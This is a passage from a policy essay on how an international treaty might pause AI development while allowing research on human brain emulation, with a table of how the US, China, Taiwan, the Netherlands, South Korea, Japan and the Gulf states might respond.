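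The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed it. A treaty could adopt both conditions, and emulation could then compete with other ways of making AI safe. But it would be hard to decide who judges whether the conditions have been met. Governments might disagree with a panel of experts about which risks matter most, and public consent would be hard to measure in China, where people often hide their political views from pollsters.

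Finke proposes that governments halt AI for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming. Governments could then accept those conditions, extend the halt by two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they agreed on how to stop it. Five years is far too short for human emulation, but governments might accept a series of renewals more readily than a single commitment lasting decades. Each renewal would also give opponents another chance to end the pause.

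Governments could halt AI in one treaty and fund a joint emulation programme in another. A state that disliked uploading could join the first and refuse the second. Sharing the programme's results would also reduce the winner's advantage, and in Roussel and colleagues' model a smaller advantage makes a pause easier to sustain.

The closest precedent is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. It grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and its members now include the United States, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia. This shows that rivals can fund a scientific project together for decades. But ITER is many years late, and a fusion reactor that doesn't work yet gives no country a military lead. Cooperation is harder when the strategic value is more obvious. Since 2011, for example, Congress has barred NASA from most direct cooperation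 with China. Finke expects a similar problem with any global AI project, because a successful one could become more powerful than many of the states that created it.

The most promising option is probably a pause that ends when conditions for safety and public consent are met, permits emulation research among other activities, and includes a joint programme that states can join later. Early brain research could begin under the exemptions that MIRI's 2025 draft allows for medical technology and other safe uses. Without a guaranteed exemption or budget, emulation research might never get as far as emulating a person, but that risk is smaller than the risk that a treaty with emulation in its title would never come into force.

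### How each required government might respond

The table gives a judgement for each of the governments whose refusal would do the most damage. The judgements about a pause are based on official statements, laws and some polling. Those about emulation are mostly inferred from research programmes, religious politics and laws about the body, because no government has taken a position on it.

China's position is the most likely to change. Leicht and Singer think Beijing rejects a slowdown more because of its rivalry with the United States than because of a permanent commitment, and that it may soften as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That would improve the prospects for a pause, but new worries about American motives or dangerous software would still give Beijing no particular reason to want emulated brains.

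| Government | Likely view of a pause | Likely view of emulation | Main obstacle | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President opposed; some support in Congress | Sceptical, but unwilling to let China lead | 34 senators could block a treaty | Good on a pause; fair on public views of uploading; none on emulation as its purpose |
| China | Opposed for now; might accept equal limits with easier access to chips | Interested in the science; would insist on control | Distrust of the United States and of foreign inspectors | Fair on a pause; weak on emulation |
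| Taiwan | Would probably follow Washington if its security were protected | Unknown | Beijing won't sign beside it, and its economy depends on chips | Weak |
| Netherlands | Would probably join a halt that the US and China had agreed | Cautious, with pressure for ethical limits | Lost sales for ASML | Weak |
| South Korea | Reluctant, but likely to follow the US | Unknown; some commercial interest | Memory-chip exports and organised Protestant opposition | Weak |
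| Japan | Reluctant, but likely to follow the US | Open to the research, strict about consent | Equipment exports and long-standing caution over brain death | Weak |
| Gulf states | Reluctant, but dependent on American chips | Unknown; rulers could probably manage religious objections | Expensive data centres with less to do | Very weak |
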